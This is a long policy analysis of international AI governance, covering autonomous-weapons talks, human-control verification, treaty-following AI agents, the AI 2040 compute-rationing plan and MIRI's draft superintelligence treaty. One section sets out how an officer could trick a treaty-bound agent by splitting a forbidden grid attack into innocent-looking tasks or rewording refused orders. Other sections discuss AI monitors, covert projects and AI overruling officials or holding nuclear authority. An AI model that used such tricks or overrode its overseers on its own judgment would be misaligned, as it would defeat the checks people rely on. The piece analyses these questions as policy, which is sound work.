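The group reached consensus partly by leaving out disputed text. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said he dropped one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which implies a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. His explanation appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript produced by speech recognition.

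The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a second automatic transcript, covers a preparatory meeting held the following week. Austria complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama regretted that the elements lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. Italy's delegate described this control as "exercised directly or indirectly". Indirect control could include a commander's decision to mark out a search area and do nothing more.

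The positions that governments took at that meeting and at the conference in November were far apart.

| Government | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary norms, and more time to work out how existing law applies |
| Russia | Existing law is enough, and each state should choose its own forms of human control |
| China | A further mandate that all parties can accept |
| India | More discussion, and no rules that stigmatise new technology |
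| France | Willing to negotiate an instrument, but also to accept less |
| Austria | Immediate negotiations on a binding protocol |

At the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations. According to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the conference ended early on 21 November after a night of bargaining. The parties gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

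ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The experts' new task is somewhat more demanding because they now have to draft an instrument, not just list what it might contain, but the same states can block the result in 2028.

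Most governments want to go faster. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of binding rules, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST says the figure includes states that are only open to negotiating them. A year earlier, 156 states voted for a General Assembly committee resolution urging the experts to finish their elements with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Five voted against and eight abstained.

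Those states could write a treaty without the others, as an earlier group did with landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the landmine ban, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it after Russia invaded Ukraine. South Africa wants binding negotiations but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. Like the convention on the eight-hour day, a separate treaty would be weak because the competitors that matter most would stay outside it.

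### Why human control is hard to check

Even with a binding treaty, inspectors would struggle to tell whether an army was complying. They can count missiles or measure a gun's range, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval and one that fires by itself can differ only in one setting. An army could show inspectors the first version, then send the second to every unit overnight.

The expert group did not solve this problem even for states' own legal reviews of their weapons. In September, the United States and France both listed the review of modified systems as unresolved. France also listed the question of how far a system may change its own mission parameters. Such changes could weaken human control without anyone installing an update.

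A person in the chain of command may also decide very little. Suppose software recommends 300 targets an hour to one officer, who has 12 seconds for each. Properly checking who is in a building, what stands next to it and how old the information is might take ten minutes. The officer could do six such checks an hour, so the army would need 50 officers to check every target. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, the software makes 15 mistakes an hour. An officer who checked six recommendations an hour at random and approved the rest would find about one mistake every three hours and 20 minutes, and would approve about 49 others in that time.

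In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target proposed by an AI system called Lavender before approving a strike in Gaza. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

A treaty could limit how many strikes one officer approves in an hour, which is easier to measure than the quality of a person's judgement. Inspectors would need the army's logs, but no army will show a rival its targets during a war. Cryptography could partly solve this problem. Each day the army could run its log through a function that produces a short code, then give that code to the other side. The code reveals nothing useful about the targets, but any later change to the log would produce a different code. If investigators asked about a strike after the war, the army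 could show them that day's log, and they could compare its code with the one from that day to check that nobody had changed the log.

This would not expose a log that was false from the start, a weapon that the army kept off the log, or an officer who let ten minutes pass without looking at the file. The chance of catching a changed setting on a drone is probably far below the 50% required in the two-country example. Automatic nuclear launch would also frighten the government that adopted it, whereas faster drones may just help it win battles.

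### The Council of Europe convention

Civil authorities have less reason than armed forces to hide how they make decisions, and citizens can take them to court. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention applies to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. For other companies, a government can apply the convention or address the risks by other means.

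Each party must assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights and democracy, and consider banning uses that it finds incompatible with them. If a system could significantly affect someone's rights, the authority must keep records of it. The people affected must have enough information to contest the decision and a body they can complain to.

The duty covers decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed". If a benefits official signs 200 software-drafted rulings a day, the official's signature might defeat a claim under European data protection law. The convention would still let a claimant challenge the ruling, because the software's draft substantially informed it.

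But the convention's articles do not require a person to decide. A government could automate every benefits ruling and still comply, as long as claimants had enough information to complain and somewhere to do so. If 2% of 100,000 automated refusals are wrong and one in ten of the people wrongly refused complains, the authority can correct 200 mistakes, but the other 1,800 people go without money they are owed.

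The convention does not cover national defence. Governments also do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security or, in most cases, to research on systems not yet in use. The security exemption could become quite wide if, for example, a border agency argued that software for screening asylum seekers protects national security.

The signatories include the European Union, the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, Ukraine and Israel, but not China. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. In September 2025, a year after it opened for signature, it had none. Parties must report to one another on what they have done, much as ILO members do, but face no penalties. American ratification looks unlikely under Trump, who told foreign leaders in November 2026 that his government opposes "robust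 regulation" of AI.

### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

As officials hand more of their work to AI agents, states could build the rules of an agreement into the agents. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes agents that follow their government's instructions but refuse any act that would breach a chosen treaty. If the treaty banned cyberattacks on power grids and an intelligence officer ordered an agent to shut down a neighbouring country's grid, the agent would check the order against the treaty and refuse.

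The main attraction of treaty-following agents is that other states would mainly need to know how each government had built and configured its agents, and would not have to watch everything the agents do. Close monitoring of a government's instructions would reveal its secrets, which is one reason to expect governments to reject it. Treaty-following agents could also protect a promise to share the benefits of AI, which a leading state might be tempted to break once it was far ahead.

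The article also recommends treating an agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, which avoids having to make agents legal persons. The agents could interpret a treaty by the general rules of international law, or the treaty could set its own rules and create a tribunal to settle disputes. Some of the technical groundwork exists. The company Scale AI has marketed a military model, Defense Llama, as trained partly on the laws of war, though a model trained on such laws can still help someone break them.

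The proposal has the same verification problem as human control of drones. A government could show inspectors a treaty-following agent and run an unrestricted copy elsewhere, so someone would have to verify which software runs on which computers. The government could also hire a contractor to run an unrestricted agent, because the article focuses on agents that states deploy and sets private ones aside.

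An officer might be able to trick even a genuine treaty-following agent. The officer could ask one agent to map the grid's control network, another to write a program that opens circuit breakers, supposedly for a safety test, and a third to deliver a file. Each request might look lawful by itself. The officer could also keep rewording a forbidden order. If an agent refuses the order 99% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it agrees at least once in 100 attempts is about 63%. The treaty would therefore have to require agents to remember and report the orders they refuse, which would bring back some of the monitoring that the proposal was meant to avoid.

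Letting an agent refuse orders is also in tension with keeping humans in charge, because the agent overrules an official on what a treaty means. The agent may be wrong, for instance by mistaking a lawful defence against an attack for an attack. If officials can override it, a government that wants to break the treaty can override it too. Requiring approval from a judge or another party would make abuse harder, but getting approval might take hours that a country under attack does not have.

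### Should people ever hand over such decisions?

Leaders of AI companies argued publicly in November 2026 about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. On 25 November the news site Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by the company's head, Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI head, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic.

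Anthropic responded that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All three companies sell systems that take over decisions from people, so none of them is neutral about how far that should go.

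Amodei's distinction works well for a single car but is less clear for a benefits office. One ruling is a task, but a system that rules on every claim in the country also determines how strict the policy is in practice. So authority could pass to AI one task at a time, without any single decision to hand it over.

The best argument for handing over some decisions is that AI may make them better. If doctors misjudge 5% of emergency cases and an AI system misjudges 1%, leaving 10,000 cases to the doctors means 400 more mistakes. Accuracy is a weaker argument where people disagree about the goal, as they do about how to divide a budget, because no test can show which division is correct. Plan A, the compute-rationing proposal, nevertheless envisages a handover in 2040.

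A government's ability to take decisions back from AI may matter more than who makes them today. A law could make an AI system's authority expire every five years unless parliament renewed it. Parliament would have a real choice only if the state kept enough trained people to do the work again. If a benefits office had cut its staff from 1,000 caseworkers to 20, parliament would have to renew the system's authority or let payments stop.

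## AI 2040: Plan A, a proposal to ration computing power and robots

Plan A would cover the whole transition, including who may train AI, how fast companies may add computers and robots, and how people live once most have no job. Labour law, taxes and rules on human control each cover only one part. The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published the plan in July 2026 as a year-by-year story called *AI 2040*. The group was already known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ends in human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to end their AI race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

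Plan A is "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends the main terms of a deal, then predicts what would follow if governments adopted them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, said in 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that he and his co-authors see a 5% to 20% chance that governments will do something like it. Even if governments carried it out, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He recommends it anyway because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI in the current race.

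### The deal of 2029

In the scenario, AI is the main issue in the American election of 2028, and the new president offers China a deal. Both countries stop developing more capable AI for about six months while they set up monitoring, then resume cautiously. Each government regulates its own companies. Neither can overrule the other, but each can see what the other's companies are doing and object. Over the next year or two, other countries that have large AI programmes or help make chips join them in a group called the Consortium.

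Plan A requires companies to publish their algorithms, the methods that determine how much they get out of their chips, so the United States gives up its lead in algorithms. It keeps a lead in compute, but that lead shrinks from ten times as much as China has before the deal to less than twice as much by 2040, according to figures in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson.

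Under Plan A, China would have to admit inspectors. Kokotajlo expects China to want the deal only if its leaders come to fear losing control of AI or realise they won't catch up. He thinks the United States may be harder to persuade, since a country in the lead can easily conclude that things are going well.

### Finding the chips

Only a few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them, so inspectors at the factories could track every new chip to its buyer. To find chips already sold, inspectors would start with the makers' customer records and the largest data centres, which are hard to hide because each can use as much electricity as a power station produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario.

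The 98.5% figure is the share of chips that inspectors would find, whereas the two-country example depended on the chance of catching a cheat. Inspectors could find that share and have no idea where the rest were. "Plan A" therefore assumes that a government hides as many chips as it can, and examines how much it could do with them. A country with 5 million chips could hide 75,000. In the paper's worked example, the Chinese Communist Party assembles smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station.

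"AI 2040: Plan A" calculates that a covert project using hidden chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Compute in the monitored data centres would grow about 100-fold by 2033, so the hidden chips would fall from 1.5% of the total to about 0.015%. But the covert project could copy every method that the open projects published, which would partly make up for its lack of compute.

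Some people worry that 100,000 hidden chips could produce superintelligence within two years. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, they should worry even more about the present, because companies with far more chips could do it in a few months. This is a good reason to want some kind of deal, but it doesn't show that Plan A would hold, since inspectors might not find a covert project within two years. *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), a list of open questions, acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and notes that team members' intuitions differed.

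Smuggling could make the chip count inaccurate even if neither government meant to cheat. Traders have brought chips into China in breach of American export controls, and the Chinese government may not know where they all are. If it could account for only 90% of the chips that American records suggested were in China, it could not prove that the rest were not in a secret project. Kokotajlo would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

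Several readers objected that tracing chips would lead to an "Orwellian dystopia". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026) responds that people in Silicon Valley tend to foresee a world dictatorship in what officials in Washington consider ordinary regulation. The response seems fair for now, because about 99% of the compute that matters is in large data centres, so nobody would have to search laptops. That may change, since chips and algorithms improve every year. *Introducing Plan A* concedes that once a university's computers could train a dangerous AI, preventing this might take measures that look authoritarian. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

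### Monitored data centres and published research

Governments would move the chips they found to licensed data centres that the other side could inspect. Data centres that serve customers would work much as they do now, and customers' conversations would stay private. Data centres that train new AI would publish logs of their activity, including how engineers trained each model and what values they tried to give it. Companies would not publish the finished models, because terrorists could then strip out the safeguards.

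*Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) describes the purpose of transparency as learning "what's scary" and then stopping it. Safety researchers everywhere could learn from each company's mistakes, and neither a chief executive nor a president could easily train an AI to be secretly loyal to them. Published logs would also make the deal easier to enforce. A company inspected once a month has up to a month to do something forbidden, and the inspector may not recognise it. Rival companies that read the logs every day would have the expertise to recognise it and a motive to report it.

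Companies protect these methods as trade secrets, and Kokotajlo thinks full publication is probably the part of the plan least likely to happen. His fallback is to give several independent auditors access to the underlying records. Alternatively, an auditor's AI could search the records inside the data centre, report only whether the company has broken a rule, and then be deleted. Nobody has yet built a device that both governments could trust to do this.

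Monitoring would be cheap. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would then add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre, or $50 million to $500 million for a $50 billion site. The group expects that a crash programme would have the devices ready in 6 to 18 months. Until then, inspectors could check by hand that the chips were switched off, but the chips would earn nothing. If AI services brought in $500 billion a year, switching them off for six months would cost $250 billion, at least 25 times the price of the devices. Governments therefore have a strong reason to pay for the devices before they have a deal.

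### A shared ceiling on capability

From the early 2030s, the United States and China would set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. Companies in any member country could train AI up to the limit. In the mid-2030s, once AI matched the best human experts in almost every field, the two governments would stop raising the limit.

The authors chose that level because they think people could still control such AI. AI systems from other companies would monitor everything it did, and testers would keep trying to get past these monitors so that engineers could fix the weaknesses. Human experts could also still judge whether an expert-level AI had done its work properly, which they couldn't do for a superintelligence.

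Billions of copies would then work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals people want it to have. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in ten years, but he thinks a billion AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, plausibly could in a few years.

People would thus depend on AI that they did not fully trust for advice on how to make AI trustworthy. Plan A tries to avoid this problem by first using ordinary experiments and close monitoring to make expert-level AI honest, and only then giving it the harder research. Kokotajlo's greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve a dangerous system because they believe it is safe. He thinks this is most likely in the first years, when regulators know least.

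If alignment took longer than expected, governments could extend the pause. "AI 2040: Plan A" favors keeping any extension short, because agreements break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026, and the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years. If a deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and an 8% chance of lasting fifty.

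### The handover of 2040

By 2040 in the scenario, governments are confident that they have solved alignment, and they give AI final authority over a few ultimate powers, including nuclear weapons. *Introducing Plan A* explains that people, including the American president and China's leader, would still make policy and day-to-day decisions, but the AI in charge of the missiles would refuse to cooperate if someone attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear strike for no reason. The handover is meant to make the peace permanent, because once AI is safe, the main remaining danger is that people will break the deal or start a war.

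This would contradict the American and Chinese statement of 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also be hard to limit the AI to ultimate powers, because an AI that blocks coups has to decide what counts as a coup. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be president, with the supreme court split five to four between them. By following either claimant's orders, the AI would in effect choose the president, and therefore much of the country's policy.

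An expiry date might work for an AI that rules on benefit claims, but it would not help much with an AI that controls missiles, because anyone staging a coup could use the same procedure to take the missiles back. Kokotajlo stresses that the plan does not force a handover in 2040, and that people in the scenario choose one only because they have solved the problems that would make it dangerous.

### Special zones and permits

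AI that matched human experts would transform the economy even if it never got smarter, because companies could copy it. The human population grows by about 1% a year, while the number of AI workers would grow as fast as factories could make chips and robots. Kokotajlo expects that number to double once or twice a year. Once AI workers outnumbered people, the whole economy would grow at nearly the same rate. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, or about 28 million people, compared with more than 160 million today.

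Growth this fast could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would grow by 25% a year relative to China's (2.5/2 = 1.25). After ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would be about nine times what it was at the start (1.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.3).

To prevent this, Consortium members confine AI-run industry to special economic zones that other members can monitor. They also cap the growth of their stocks of robots and compute at fourfold a year. A company needs a permit for each robot or chip it adds and can buy or sell permits, as in the European Union's cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions.

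Four times as many machines would produce less than four times as much, because land, energy and raw materials grow more slowly. If output rose with the square root of the number of machines, four times as many machines would double it. Kokotajlo describes roughly this limit on growth, one doubling a year. The Windfall Trust, which follows research on AI and the economy, puts growth in the scenario at 50% for 2032 in its *Brief #14* (2026), while 80,000 Hours puts it at about 85% by 2032–33. The Windfall Trust adds that critics dispute the plan's assumptions about how quickly AI would spread.

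It is also unclear whether the cap would restrict anything. The scenario allows the United States 80 million robots in 2032. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year for now, and finds that production across all types of robot doubles about every three years. If makers sold 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and sales doubled every three years, annual sales would reach only 200,000 in 2032. But shipments in the first half of 2026 were more than five times as high as a year earlier, and if that growth continued, annual sales would pass 60 million in 2031.

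### The citizens' dividend

The American government sells the permits and pays the proceeds to its citizens. In the scenario, a robot permit costs about $200,000 in 2032. If the cap rises that year from 20 million robots to 80 million, the government sells 60 million permits and raises $12 trillion, more than a third of current annual US GDP. Divided among 345 million people, this comes to about $35,000 each. Permits for compute would bring in more.

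Summaries of the scenario differ on the first payment. *Introducing Plan A* puts it at $25,000 per person in 2033, while other accounts put it at $45,000 in 2032. The figure based on robot permits falls between the two. It would be about $46,000 if all 80 million robots needed a new permit that year, not just the 60 million added.

*Introducing Plan A* also reports that the dividend reaches $1.6 million per person in 2035. For 345 million people, that would total about $550 trillion, or nearly 18 times the country's present annual output. At 85% growth a year, the economy would need almost five years to grow that large. The amount is adjusted for extreme deflation, so a robot-built house that sells for $20,000 might count as the $400,000 it used to cost. The adjusted amount would be a poor guide to the price of things that robots cannot make more of, such as land in city centers.

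The revenue depends on permits staying expensive. A robot that earned its owner $70,000 a year after running costs would pay back a $200,000 permit in about three years, but each robot would earn less as robots became more common. In 2033 the cap would allow another 240 million robots. If permits fell to $50,000 each, the government would again raise $12 trillion, but at $20,000 each it would raise only $4.8 trillion.

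Permits would be harder to escape than taxes on profits, because a company that moved its robots to another Consortium country would still need permits there. Kokotajlo argues the dividend would also spread economic power more widely than uncontrolled growth would. But a government funded by permits would not need its citizens' work, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

In the scenario, the United States later extends the dividend to people in other countries as a form of foreign aid, but at a lower rate. Kokotajlo calls this a prediction and says he would prefer equal payments in the long run. Shared equally among the world's 8.3 billion people, the $12 trillion would come to about $1,450 each.

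The caps and the dividend might also come after many of the job losses. AI could replace desk workers before robots were ready for most physical work, yet the robot caps begin only in 2032. A claims handler who lost her job in early 2030 would wait two or three years for her first dividend, and her severance pay would probably run out well before then. A government could close much of this gap by selling compute permits and paying out the proceeds as soon as the deal began.

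### Dividing the permits

Critics see no obvious way to divide robot permits between the United States and China. Plausible rules would divide 100 million permits, for example, in very different ways.

| Rule for dividing 100 million permits | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 million | 50 million |
| Population | 80 million | 20 million |
| Current economic output | 39 million | 61 million |
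| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | 90 million | 10 million |
| Compute owned before the deal | 9 million | 91 million |

Letting each country's stock of robots grow fourfold from its present level would preserve China's large lead. The United States might accept that in return for a similar lead in compute, but neither side would see the trade as even, because a country with most of the robots could build factories and weapons much faster. Chinese local governments would also have investments to defend. Guangdong province has pledged around $130 billion to replace workers with machines, according to *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, from CSIS, a think tank in Washington.

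Negotiators would then have to agree on what a robot is. CSET's *RFI Response Section 232 National Security Investigation of Imports of Robotics*, a submission to the US government from a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes the international industry's definition, under which a robot must be programmable to move in at least two axes with some autonomy. The industry explicitly excludes drones and self-driving cars. Under that definition, a company would pay $200,000 for a permit to use a robot that unloads a lorry, but would pay nothing to use software that drives the lorry.

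Governments could add vehicles and drones to the list, but manufacturers could design around the list, as they could with a robot tax. Counting parts might work better. Inspectors could track high-precision reducers from the factory, much as they would track chips, at least until engineers found a way to build good robots without such reducers.

### Stored-up compute

For much of the 2030s, Plan A would hold back improvements in AI software while companies kept building data centres. Davidson warns that if the deal broke down, all that compute would be available for a race.

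Compute in the scenario grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and 14 hours in 2040 (625 times faster).

Plan A would let the United States and China destroy each other's new compute. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a related form of deterrence, in which a state that tried to dominate through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Plan A would make the sabotage easy by design. Each country's new chips would stop working unless the other country kept sending them a code. The United States would also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put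 its own in Canada, so that each could seize the other's without attacking its homeland. If the deal collapsed, both countries would fall back to roughly the compute they had before it.

Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect cheating in time. If detection took three days in 2040, the explosion would be over before they reported it. By then, the cheating country might also have disabled the codes and flown in troops to defend its data centres.

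He is most concerned that nobody would choose to destroy the compute. A country that punished a cheat would lose its own data centres in return, so the fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here deter punishment. Both sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because otherwise the cheat could quickly rebuild.

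The threat to destroy the compute would weaken as the share of the economy that depends on it grew. Suppose a country would lose a share s of its economy by destroying the compute, and sees a chance q that the cheat's AI will completely ruin it otherwise. On economic grounds, it should act only if q is greater than s. With s at 5% in 2030, a 10% risk of ruin would be enough. With s at 70% in 2038, the country would hold back unless it put the risk above 70%. A cheat would also have more to lose as s grew, but that would deter it only if it expected the other country to act.

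China would have another reason to hold back, because Davidson calculates that destroying the new compute would cut China's total from more than half of America's to a tenth. As a possible fix, he mentions letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the deal, without waiting for human approval. That would conflict with the Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, at least as Bessent described it.

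Kokotajlo wants destruction to involve a large loss, so that nobody threatens it over a tariff. He accepts that a country might let a rival go ahead if it thought the result would probably be fine. Even then, he argues, the world would have gained several years of safety research. The value of those years depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that if extinction were already 99% likely, a faster explosion could hardly increase the danger. If the risk were 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion altogether, the stored compute could make the world much less safe.

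Davidson would instead start by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement broke down, there would then be no stockpile of compute to race with. Governments could switch to building data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to demolish ones already in use. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Extra compute could also allow safer designs, which might need ten times as much.

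A covert project can also steal new software more easily than a data centre, so the choice depends partly on whether covert projects or a breakdown of the deal is the greater danger. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026) says a breakdown is the bigger and more underrated risk, which favours Davidson's order.

### Host countries and disputes

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026) that Plan A treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and not as sovereign states. Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refused, another country would volunteer, because a host would gain money, jobs and some power over how AI develops. But a small country might not be able to hold that power safely. If the United States built $2 trillion of data centres in Mongolia, they would be worth about 80 times what Mongolia produces in a year, and both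 superpowers would have a strong reason to interfere in its elections.

The arrangement would need more hosts as other countries caught up. Europe, for example, would have to put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. Neither power could then destroy all of Europe's compute on its own, and Davidson points out that China and Europe could cheat together.

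The plan also has no procedure for settling disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) argues that the plan is only half a deal because it gives a lot of detail on making compute visible and destructible but almost none on how the parties would make decisions. Kokotajlo presents this as realistic. In one of his examples, a Chinese company develops AI that learns on the job, the United States considers this dangerous, and the Chinese regulator disagrees. The two governments would argue, threaten tariffs and bargain. He compares this to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, whose officials coordinated constantly without trusting each other. He hopes that a more formal process would develop over time.

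That leaves a wide gap between a complaint and the destruction of both countries' data centres. Withholding permits could help to fill it. For a serious breach, the Consortium could let a country's robot numbers triple in a year instead of quadrupling. A country with 20 million robots would then end the year with 60 million rather than 80 million. At $200,000 each, the 20 million lost permits would be worth $4 trillion, a heavy penalty but not a ruinous one. Someone would still have to rule that a breach had happened, and a panel with equal numbers of American and Chinese members could easily deadlock.

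### Whether governments would agree

Much of the criticism concerns politics. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why an American government that feared superintelligence would leave it to private companies when it could take them over. Friedman argues that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which all help make chips, would bargain hard over their own interests, though the plan assumes that worldwide participation would be "surprisingly easy".

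Kokotajlo agrees that the deal is unlikely, but he thinks political limits can shift quickly. His evidence includes about 100 war games in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. In some of them, the American and Chinese players agreed to shut down AI, but usually too late. About ten games began with both countries willing to try Plan A, and these went much better on average.

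Some of the games still ended in disaster. In about two of them, governments limited compute without requiring companies to publish their research, so safety research made little progress. A new American administration then lifted the limits, and AI took over. Such games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but they can show which parts of a plan depend on each other.

The plan may also start too late. In July 2026 Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which is before the deal begins in the scenario. In November his group shortened its forecasts again. Everyone who wrote that update now thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down.

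Kokotajlo now wishes the scenario had begun with American regulation, followed by a request that China match it. He suggests that AI companies should use at most 20% of their compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. He thinks research and training may now take about half. He guesses the limit would slow progress by 25% to 50%. It would slow China too, because Chinese companies copy many American advances. Congress could pass such a rule without waiting for a treaty, and Kokotajlo expects officials could check compliance fairly easily, since they would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing.

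## MIRI's draft agreement to stop short of superintelligence

Plan A would let AI catch up with the best human experts and, once it seemed safe, overtake them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to stop AI development well before that point, possibly for decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a proposed treaty, with a commentary on each article. Much of the transfer of work and decisions to AI could continue under the treaty, because it would limit how capable AI can become but not how widely people use the AI they already have.

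Companies make AI models with an automated process that sets the billions of numbers determining a model's behaviour, so engineers cannot write in the goals they want or find out a model's goals by reading the numbers. Scher and colleagues argue for a halt because they think that a superintelligence built this way would plausibly cause human extinction, and that developers are not on course to solve the problem in time. Readers who find this too pessimistic may still accept part of the argument, since many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10% and governments strictly regulate nuclear plants for risks hundreds of times smaller. In a later version of the paper, Scher and colleagues add that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

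The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI has this ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised development beyond the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### The coalition and its models

The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the agreement. In an emergency the body's director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

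Other members would have little say, because the council could amend the treaty by itself. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's leaders, has a council of 15 instead. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and most decisions need only a majority. That would be fairer to smaller countries, but they could outvote the United States and China, and neither is likely to accept that.

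Most of the clauses have a precedent, usually in arms control.

| Part of the draft | Model |
|---|---|
| General duty not to build superintelligence | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Numerical limit on training | Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons |
| Inventory of chips | Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which listed warships, and the START I nuclear treaty of 1991 |
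| Inspectors at chip factories | The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which allowed 13 years of inspections at former missile plants |
| Cameras in data centres | The International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses more than 1,400 cameras |
| Secrecy for dangerous research | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 |
| Inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention |

Scher and colleagues point out that a precedent shows that a clause is feasible, but not that it will work. The clause on short-notice inspections is also weaker than its precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention, an inspection that one member requests goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. MIRI's draft requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its satellites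 and spies, and on whistleblowers, to whom the draft promises asylum.

### Limits on training

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that the computers perform.

| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They set the training limit at 10²⁴ operations because that was slightly below what the leading models of August 2025 had used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Between 50 and 100 models were already over the limit, and anyone can download many of them. The draft lets people keep using these models but sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training, to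 prevent large improvements.

Suppose a company wants to train a model to review contracts, using 3 × 10²³ FLOP on 1,000 H100s, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so the run takes about three and a half days. The company's chips must already be in a registered data centre. Before it starts, it must show the technical body its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The company may use only methods on an approved list, and must hand over copies of the model on request. If the monitors see worrying abilities, they can order the company to stop.

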